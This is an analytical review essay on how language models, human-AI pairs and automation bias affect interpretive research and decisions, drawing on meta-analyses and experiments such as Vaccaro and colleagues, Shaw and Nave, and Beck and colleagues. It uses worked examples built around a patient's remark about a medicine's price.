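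In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) recommend treating a model like a competent second-year student and leaving people to form the categories, make the coding decisions and build the theory. Their argument rests mainly on evidence that models handle context and hidden meaning unreliably and don't recognise their own limits, so much of it would no longer apply if models overcame these weaknesses. Heidari and Mohseni reach the same recommendation, but their argument would still apply because they assume from the start that models have overcome them.

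The claim that AI cannot make meaning could be a testable claim or a commitment. Researchers can test it if it means that models miss what patients imply. But if it means that only someone with a life of their own can make meaning, no test score could count against it. Critics of the claim who cite a model's good performance answer only the testable version. The environmental objection is separate from both, because its force depends on how much harm the technology does and how people weigh that harm against its benefits.

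Boudourides also warns of *semantic homogenisation*, in which a model favours the most common interpretation and erases unusual ones. A model might label a relationship "friendship" when members of a marginalised group understand it as "protective solidarity". Boudourides attributes this to the way language models predict probable text, and expects it to persist across model generations. This is still a claim about what models can do, so researchers could test it by giving successive models interviews that contain unusual meanings and counting how many each one preserves. The result would also matter for the argument in Times Higher Education that shutting out AI tools affects whose experiences get heard, since tools that erase unusual accounts would affect that too.

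People can ask whether a methodological commitment suits their purpose, even though no benchmark can refute it. A study of what it is like for patients when nobody explains a decision to them may need a reflexive account of the interviews, while a clinic that only wants patients to resume their medicine may have little use for one.

### How closely models match human interpretation

Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, distinguish four levels of meaning-making. A description of the remark about price would be that the patient stopped when the price changed, and its category would be "cost". An interpretation would be that she expected an explanation and lost trust when none came. A theoretical account might use the remark as evidence for a general theory of how institutions lose trust. The team placed 300 pieces of work on a map that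 included these levels, and most of the existing systems clustered around description and categorising. This indicates what developers have built so far, which may be less than the underlying models could do.

Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, measured the gap between human and model interpretations. They analysed five sets of survey comments about work, using a form of thematic analysis based on Braun and Clarke's, and had two models, Sonnet 3.5 and Nova Pro, summarise each set in three themes. They ran each model ten times per set and scored its most frequent output by checking which concepts it shared with the human analysis. A model that captured three of the human analysis's four concepts but added one unsupported concept would score 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

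| Survey responses | Human analysis | Sonnet 3.5 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The models did much better on measures of textual similarity. On the set of 100 responses, Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.91 on one such measure and only 0.35 on shared concepts, so a summary can resemble the source closely and still miss much of what the human analysts found in it. The scores only weakly support Perez and colleagues' conclusion that the models improved with more data. Sonnet 3.5 did best on the smallest set, and Nova Pro did almost as well with 200 responses as with 800.

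The human scores are high partly because the standard came from the human analysis. A model that found different but defensible themes would lose points, and Perez and colleagues acknowledge that their standard reflects one situated interpretation. Braun and Clarke would presumably object to scoring reflexive coding for accuracy at all. The results are also poor evidence of what current models can do, because Sonnet 3.5 is much older than Claude Opus 5.5, the model Heidari and Mohseni used while writing their paper.

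For *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write a one-sentence interpretation of each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Four trained human evaluators then rated a sample of 60 interpretations on a scale from 1 to 5, with three evaluators rating each one. GPT-5.1 had the highest average, 4.05, and Command R+ the lowest, 3.48. GPT-5.1 scored higher for coherence (4.78) than for capturing the intended meaning (3.83) or preserving nuance (3.53).

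Each model's average came from just 12 interpretations, and the models weren't rated on the same excerpts, so the ranking is uncertain. The evaluators rated no interpretations by people, so nobody knows whether a researcher would have scored above 4.05. The evaluators also didn't agree closely with one another. The reliability of a single evaluator's ratings was between 0.49 and 0.55, where 1 would be perfect, and averaging three evaluators raised it to between 0.74 and 0.78. The averages are useful evidence of quality, but they don't settle which interpretations are correct.

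Han and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grade the interpretations. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that she was astonished. The human evaluators gave this interpretation 4.89, but the model judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added information the speaker had not explicitly stated. In another case, the judge gave full marks to an interpretation that the human evaluators rated 2.22. A judge that grades this way would probably score "cost" higher than "distrust", since only "cost" stays close to the patient's words. Researchers who follow Heidari and Mohseni in delegating validation would therefore need to keep automated checks of quotations separate from automated grades for interpretations.

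Other studies have reported closer matches. According to redasadki.me's *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, one focus-group study found that model-assisted work reproduced over 90% of researchers' sub-themes, but its themes were broader and vaguer, and it sometimes missed rare ones. The article also describes a study in which models' coding errors were related to characteristics of the people who produced the texts. If a model misread older patients more often than younger ones, for example, a high average score could hide a serious distortion in the interview study.

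### The price remark under each position

Under Heidari and Mohseni's test, the model could suggest codes for all 1,000 excerpts, find similar remarks and check the quotations. The researcher would decide whether the price remark expressed distrust, and would have to defend that decision without the model's help. The test sets no minimum number of excerpts for him to read. In Boudourides's example, a model labels 200 interview excerpts and a researcher inspects a random 20% of the output. At that rate, he would leave the model's labels on 800 of his 1,000 excerpts unchecked. He could defend his reading of the price remark, but if he claimed that distrust was rare across the study, his claim would depend on those unchecked labels.

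If he followed the refusal, he would do the coding himself and explain how his own experience with the hospital bill had shaped it. He might have to work with fewer interviews and could miss the cluster of complaints at one clinic that a model would have found in an afternoon. But no model would have influenced which remarks he compared or which codes he considered. A colleague with a different history might choose "cost", and neither would necessarily be wrong.

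Neither position guarantees that the researcher will understand the patient better than the model does. Heidari and Mohseni give him the final judgement even though they assume the model is more accurate, and Jowsey and colleagues defend a method that doesn't treat coding as accurate or inaccurate. The clinic could run the experiment that King's approach suggests without settling either argument first. If a lower price brought back more patients than a phone call did, the clinic could reduce its prices even if the researcher still defended "distrust" as the meaning of the remark.

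## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

Heidari and Mohseni would leave interpretation to the researcher even if the researcher and the model did worse together than the model did alone. Supporters of learning partnerships expect the pair to gain something from working together, so that result would count against their view. King's rule also depends on how well the pair performs, since it gives authority to a combination of person and machine only where that combination has proved the most reliable.

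Suppose the researcher judges 80% of cases correctly, the model judges 90%, and together they reach 86%. The pair does better than the researcher alone, which the literature calls *augmentation*. But it does worse than the model alone, so it has not achieved *complementarity*, which many papers call *synergy*.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The usual starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included a paper only if it reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together, with enough detail to calculate the differences. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met these criteria, which the researchers had registered in advance. Those papers covered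 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

Each effect size is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* = −0.23 means the pair scored on average 2.3 points lower than the party it was compared with.

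The pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than the better of the two parties:

| Effect sizes included | Pair compared with the better party (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
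| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Publication bias probably doesn't explain why pairs did worse overall than the better party alone, since journals would be more likely to favour studies in which the pair succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of that bias in the comparison with people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.64 may be too high. The comparison with the better party also slightly disadvantages pairs in small experiments, because a party that scores well by luck becomes the standard. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

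In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce an open-ended response. The difference between the two kinds was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The gain on creation tasks was not, and it was estimated from only 34 effect sizes. The interview study includes both kinds of task. Choosing between "cost" and "distrust" is a decision, and coming up with "unexplained price change" is closer to creation.

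Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks went better because the work divides naturally. A person can supply the idea for a document and leave the routine passages to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide little evidence either way.

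### Why the stronger party matters

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more than the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a team that used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pairs 69%, so the pairs would have done better by always following the AI. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pairs 90%, well above either alone.

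A simple average of the two judgements can't produce that 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI has made a mistake. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem that a pair generally can't beat both its members by following a rule based only on each one's overall accuracy, so somebody needs that skill to judge, case by case, which of them is right.

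If people add most on tasks where they are stronger than the machine, then as models improve, there should be fewer tasks on which a person and a machine together do better than either alone, unless people also improve or the two divide the work differently.

### Studies of generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. The intervals for the old and new losses overlap, so the loss hasn't clearly grown, but pairs using generative AI still don't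 outperform the better of the two on average.

The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. Most of this literature can therefore show that a tool helps people, but not whether the pair does better than the tool alone. Pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons, which supports the 2024 explanation. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as a hypothesis for future experiments, because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

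AI agents carried out the 2026 search, screened the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked, though it could have missed errors that both models make.

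Results in medicine are similar. Moghaddam and Alipour report that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that full complementarity was "essentially never reached". Clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice while examining the case than when they made their own judgement first, and senior clinicians gained almost nothing from advice given after their own judgement. Any rule that makes clinicians judge first would need benefits that outweigh this loss in performance.

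These findings are compatible with the many papers that recommend such tools. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for teams, usually on short-term measures of a single task. A team can show such benefits and still do worse than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on language models preliminary and highly uncertain.

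Single experiments are often too small to answer this question. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of success for physicians with AI assistance were 1.24 times those of the AI alone. The interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the physicians could have made the results much better or considerably worse.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a larger gap. Participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two in three overrides replaced a correct answer. More detailed advice and explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but this was because participants followed the AI more often, and they became no better at telling good advice from bad.

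Human and AI judgements together can still contain more information than either does alone. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses of written cases, because people and AI made different errors. Like the results Steyvers and colleagues got by combining judgements with software, this suggests that much of the loss occurs when a person has to decide what to do with the machine's answer.

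### Feedback and explanations

People might learn to make that decision better if they found out which answers had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities each experiment gave participants to learn. Only 10 papers included *outcome feedback*, meaning telling participants the correct answer after they respond. The median number of trials was 30, and 332 of the 370 effect sizes came from a single session.

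The average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it may have done better (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

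A plausible reason is that an explanation gives people something to test. If a researcher is told that a model labels remarks by their explicit words, and feedback shows that it often misjudges patients who hint, the researcher can learn to distrust its labels for hints. Without feedback, the same explanation may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

The evidence for this is still limited. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes in at most four papers, and no experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Papers with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other factors one at a time. They also had trial-by-trial data from three studies, in which people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about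 it.

Feedback of this kind requires an answer key, so the most promising remedy in this literature is unavailable for the price remark.

### What the averages leave untested

Even with feedback, the learning in these experiments mostly runs one way, as people discover when to trust a machine that stays the same. Moghaddam and Alipour coded the direction of adaptation in each of the 50 works they reviewed:

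| Who adapts | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 23 |
| Only the person | 12 |
| Only the machine | 8 |
| Both | 7 |

Only 11 of the 50 works observed the partners for more than one episode. These counts are not rates for the whole field, because Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of mechanisms and included benchmarks and theory as well as experiments. The seven mutual works are also varied, and include the study of Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning, a work about an AI mediator that helps groups find common ground, and a theory of how whole populations and AI systems shape each other. Berger and colleagues' count of single sessions also suggests that few studies observe partners more than once, but their count comes from experiments that measured complementarity.

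The poor averages are therefore good evidence against expecting a pair to beat the machine when the person gets one-off advice from a machine that is better than they are. We can learn little from them about a researcher and a model that have revised their codes together for a year. Long collaboration could make pairs better or worse, so supporters of partnership still have to show the gain they expect.

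*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), one of the few studies to return to the same group of people, suggests that AI assistance can stop helping as people improve. Raters checked facts with and without AI assistance in several waves. Between the first wave and the third, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the form of assistance that had worked best earlier no longer gave a significant benefit (p = 0.647). A supporter of partnership could reasonably reply that the assistance should have changed as the raters improved, but that idea needs to be tested.

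### An experiment on mutual adaptation

The test needs a task with known correct answers, so that researchers can check whether the pair is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. One suitable task is judging from interviews whether patients had stopped taking a medicine. Researchers could randomly assign coders to four arrangements for twelve weekly sessions, with new interviews each week. The accuracies below are invented to show how to read the result.

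| | Model stays fixed | Model remembers the coder's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Coder gets no feedback | 80% | 85% |
| Coder gets feedback | 84% | 92% |

Feedback alone adds 4 points and the model's memory alone adds 5. If these effects added up, the group with both would reach 89%, but it reaches 92%. The partnership view predicts this 3-point difference because it appears only when both sides learn.

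Two more comparisons would rule out simpler explanations. In a fifth group, both sides would learn, but each coder's model would remember a different coder's corrections. If this group also reached 92%, the gain would come from practice and extra data rather than from the partners adapting to each other. The researchers would also need to test coders working alone with feedback, and a model working alone with the correct answers to past cases in its memory. If that model reached 94%, the pair would have learned together without achieving complementarity.

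Moghaddam and Alipour set out the minimum that such a study should measure. The same partners should work together repeatedly, and each session should compare the pair with the better of the two working alone. Researchers should also track over time how often people rely on the machine appropriately, since most studies report only a final figure. The fact-checking result shows why the solo scores need to be measured again each session, because a pair that beats the coder's first-week score might do no better than he now does alone. Researchers could also test for a shared understanding by having each partner predict the other's answers on new interviews.

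The type of feedback would also matter. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested AI recommendations without giving people feedback and found no overall learning. It proposes comparing feedback about the true answer, about the AI's accuracy, and about both the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation. This would show whether people were learning about the AI's reliability or their own.

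Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need about 1,400 coders, 350 in each of the four main groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra gain of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold. Averaging each coder's scores over several sessions would reduce that number, but the experiment would still need far more people than the two experts who classified hackers' messages with Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning software.

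The coders could also label remarks that have no answer key, such as the one about the price. The researchers could then ask them to defend their labels without using the model, and see whether coders who had learned alongside it gave better reasons than coders who had worked alone.

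## Do people still judge for themselves after seeing a machine's interpretation?

Giving the researcher the final decision about the price remark changes little if he reads the model's label, "cost", and simply accepts it. The study ends up with the same label as if the model had decided alone, except that a person is now responsible for it. Psychologists have studied this kind of deference for decades, starting with the automated aids that pilots and doctors use.

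### Findings from aviation and medicine

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran experiments in which people used an automated aid during simulated flights. Participants missed problems that the aid failed to report (errors of omission), and some followed its wrong instructions even when their own instruments contradicted them (errors of commission). Researchers still use these two types of error to recognise automation bias.

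Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed research on clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment, and found that wrong advice sometimes led clinicians to abandon correct decisions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience.

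In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained such errors mainly by attention. When an aid has worked well for months, people have little reason to watch it, so they turn to other tasks and miss its first failure. On this account, people can over-rely on an aid without deciding to trust it.

Another explanation is that accepting the model's interpretation saves effort. The researcher can accept "cost" with one click, but if he doubts it, he has to reread the excerpt, think of an alternative and perhaps write down why he chose it. Responsibility may matter too, because someone who thinks of the model as a second reader may leave it to catch mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for their accuracy, which fits both explanations.

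People can defer to one another in the same way. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes its hypotheses about AI suggestions from older work on survey coding, in which one coder reviews the codes another has assigned. That work suggested that reviewers save effort, rely on first impressions, go easier on sources they like, and assume the earlier codes follow some logic. The researcher could therefore also defer to a human assistant who suggested "cost", and an experiment that tests only AI advice can't show how much of the effect is due to the machine.

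### Cognitive surrender

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot can supply a complete answer to almost any question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it *cognitive surrender* when a person adopts such an answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over one step, such as a multiplication, and continues to reason about the rest.

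They tested 1,372 people on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

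The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. A better measure is the comparison with people working alone, who solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points, averaged over everyone with access, including those who never opened the chat.

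Whether access helps overall depends on how often the chatbot is right. If that probability is *p*, and people rely on the chatbot as they did in the experiment, their accuracy in percent is

31.5 + 39.5p.

At p = 0.5 this gives about 51%, so people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time did slightly better than people working alone. They would do worse only if the chatbot were right less than about 36% of the time. At p = 0.95 they would reach 69%.

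Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence was 77% with it and 65% without it, and did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their scores, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%), so time pressure doesn't explain most of the deference.

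In the third experiment, some participants were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Because they had feedback, their remaining deference is harder to explain as reasonable trust in a tool of unknown quality. But payment and feedback also raised accuracy on the puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points relative to working alone in the paid group, and by about 12 points in the control group. Payment and feedback improved participants' performance on the puzzles, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that they reduced the harm from wrong advice.

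These results show that people often adopt wrong answers, but are weaker evidence that people stop deliberating. A participant who thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would give the same answer as one who copied it. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

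The researcher can mark the remark as unclear and come back to it, or leave it out of the totals, instead of choosing between "cost" and "distrust". An experiment that records only right and wrong answers would not show whether he had lost this option.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

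In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult the model. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment the researchers showed people saved wrong answers instead. People in that experiment answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

The later experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. The table gives the results of the experiment that reminded them of these terms before every question. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

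| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payment, the share of right answers fell from 28% to 11% with AI advice, so some people must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. With payment, participants lost an average of about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it. Payment made people somewhat more cautious, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines. People who had never asked for it declined to answer only 1% of the questions without payment and 7% with payment.

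Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that people with AI kept the same threshold but felt more confident, and so said "I don't know" less often. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. To show that the threshold had moved, the researchers would have to find that, among people who felt equally confident, those with AI said "I don't know" less often. They list trust in the AI among the explanations that future work should separate from a lower perceived cost of answering.

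They also argue that deferring can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what people have reason to believe when they receive it. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia would not expect this one to fail on nearly every question. Marcoccia and colleagues report that newer models were frequently correct on all but the hardest question, so people who trusted a better model would often have got the right answer. Their experiments show how strongly a confident wrong answer affects people, but not how often people would be misled in ordinary use.

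### Errors that only an informed reader can catch

There is no obvious way to check answers to the film questions without watching the film. Beck and colleagues instead gave 2,784 people a task in which everything they needed was on the screen. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a suggested figure for greenhouse-gas emissions was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions but presented them as the work of an AI. They scored only the last seven tables, for which four of the suggestions were wrong.

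People caught 82% of the misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a definition in the instructions, which they had to understand to see the error. In interview coding, a misquoted sentence is like a misspelled figure, since anyone can compare it with the transcript. Coding the patient's complaint as "cost" is like breaking a definition, although no rule determines whether that code is right.

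People can also be too suspicious. On one table, the suggestion was correct, but participants had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see this, and only 21% accepted it. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of these mistakes probably happened because the task was difficult rather than because participants deferred to the machine or distrusted it.

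The experiment does test the saved-effort explanation. Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them reject fewer. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A statistical model that adjusted for other factors found no difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no meaningful difference.

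People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues conclude that those who favour automation show "dangerous overreliance", but suspicion was bound to improve accuracy in a task where most scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions and mistakenly rejects 25% of correct ones, while a more trusting person catches 55% and mistakenly rejects 10%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 72% of all suggestions correctly and the more trusting person 70%. If only one in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would score 75% and the more trusting person 88%.

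### Doctors who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

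Half of the doctors could consult the model's error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

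Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. If the model were wrong in one case in six and doctors relied on it just as much, they would lose about 5 points overall.

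This trial didn't include a group without AI, so it can't show how well the doctors would have done alone. Part of the 14-point difference may be the benefit of good advice to the first group rather than the harm of bad advice to the second. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people given wrong AI answers were 39.5 points less accurate than people given right ones, but only about 14 points less accurate than people working alone. If doctors behave similarly, most of the trial's difference would come from the benefit of good advice. Patients are still worse off, however, when their doctor follows bad advice instead of good advice. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the loss, and without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether training reduced it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning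 Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### When following the machine is rational

In these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate from a tool they had chosen for themselves:

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | 31.5% correct with wrong advice, 45.8% alone |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment | Always | "I don't know" 3% with AI, 44% without |
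| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 scored suggestions | 31% of rule-based errors caught |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Score 14 points lower than with error-free advice |

Researchers plant many errors because a realistic rate would give them too few to study. If a model were wrong on 2% of questions, 100 people answering six questions each would see only about 12 errors in total. High error rates help researchers study how people respond to wrong answers, but it would be a mistake to use those rates to forecast everyday harm. The studies might also underestimate deference, since people who see an error on every second question have more chances to become suspicious than people who see one a month.

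People do adjust to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

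If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as before and cared only about average winnings, they should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids moved in the right direction, but much too little, and the people who had seen the best version of the tool undervalued it most. Participants may have undervalued the tool partly because they had to write its instructions themselves and doubted their own ability, or because some people dislike any risk of losing money. But the result doesn't fit the idea that people automatically over-rely on AI.

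In the medical decisions that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct answers from the machine. Those clinicians had already recorded their own diagnosis, whereas people in the film and puzzle experiments could consult the AI before they had formed any view. The machines were also right most of the time, which made rejecting their answers more likely to cause mistakes, just as planting errors in a machine's answers makes trusting them more likely to cause mistakes. A person's tendency to defer may therefore be less stable than the terms "automation bias" and "under-reliance" suggest, and may depend on whether they already have an answer to defend.

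### When a check is worth its cost

Even a researcher who knows that he might defer too readily shouldn't check everything. Suppose he wants to know from each interview whether the patient stopped taking the medicine, and the model has already given an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, *d* the probability that a check catches a wrong answer, *f* the probability that a check makes him reject a right one, *H* the cost of a mistake in the final data, and *c* the cost of the check. The expected benefit of checking is

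pdH − (1 − p)fH − c.

The first term is the cost of the mistakes he catches, and the second is the cost of those he introduces. Say that a check takes 3 minutes, a mistake costs an hour of later work, he catches 80% of wrong answers, and he rejects 5% of right ones. The benefit in minutes is then

48p − 3(1 − p) − 3 = 51p − 6,

so a check is worth its cost only if the model is wrong more than about 12% of the time.

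In the earlier example, the model was wrong about 5% of the patients who spoke plainly and 35% of those who only hinted. On average, checking the transcript of a patient who spoke plainly loses the researcher about 3.5 minutes, while checking that of a patient who hinted saves him about 12. He should read all the transcripts of patients who hinted, but only a random sample of the others, so that he can notice if the model's error rate rises.

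If he caught fewer mistakes, say 31% of them, like the participants who had to apply the definitions in Beck and colleagues' experiment, checking would be worthwhile only if the model were wrong more than about 28% of the time. People therefore have the least reason to check when they are least able to recognise an error, even though the errors may matter a great deal. A second reader who catches more of them could help far more than a few more minutes of the researcher's own time.

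Without an answer key, he has no error rates to put into this calculation, so he can't use it to decide whether to reconsider "cost" as the label for the price remark. If he rereads the remark, it is because he wants to understand it or has to defend the result, as Heidari and Mohseni require.

### Why interpretation makes deference easier

AI interpretations are usually well written, which can lead people to prefer them even when they find the content no better. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) asked people to compare a human's and an AI's comments on language that demeans disabled people. Participants agreed with the two about equally when they judged the comments sentence by sentence. When asked to choose overall, 43.9% preferred the AI, 23.4% preferred the human, and the rest had no preference. The paper suggests that the AI's comments may have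 seemed more coherent, better formatted or easier to interpret.

The model also gives reasons for its interpretation. It might explain that the patient mentions the price first and that many other patients who complain about price have stopped the medicine. Both reasons could be true, but the model could probably have made an equally plausible case for "distrust" if asked. So after reading a good argument for "cost", the researcher still knows little about whether there is a better argument for something else. Berger and colleagues' analysis points to the same danger, since explanations without feedback were associated with worse results for people and AI together.

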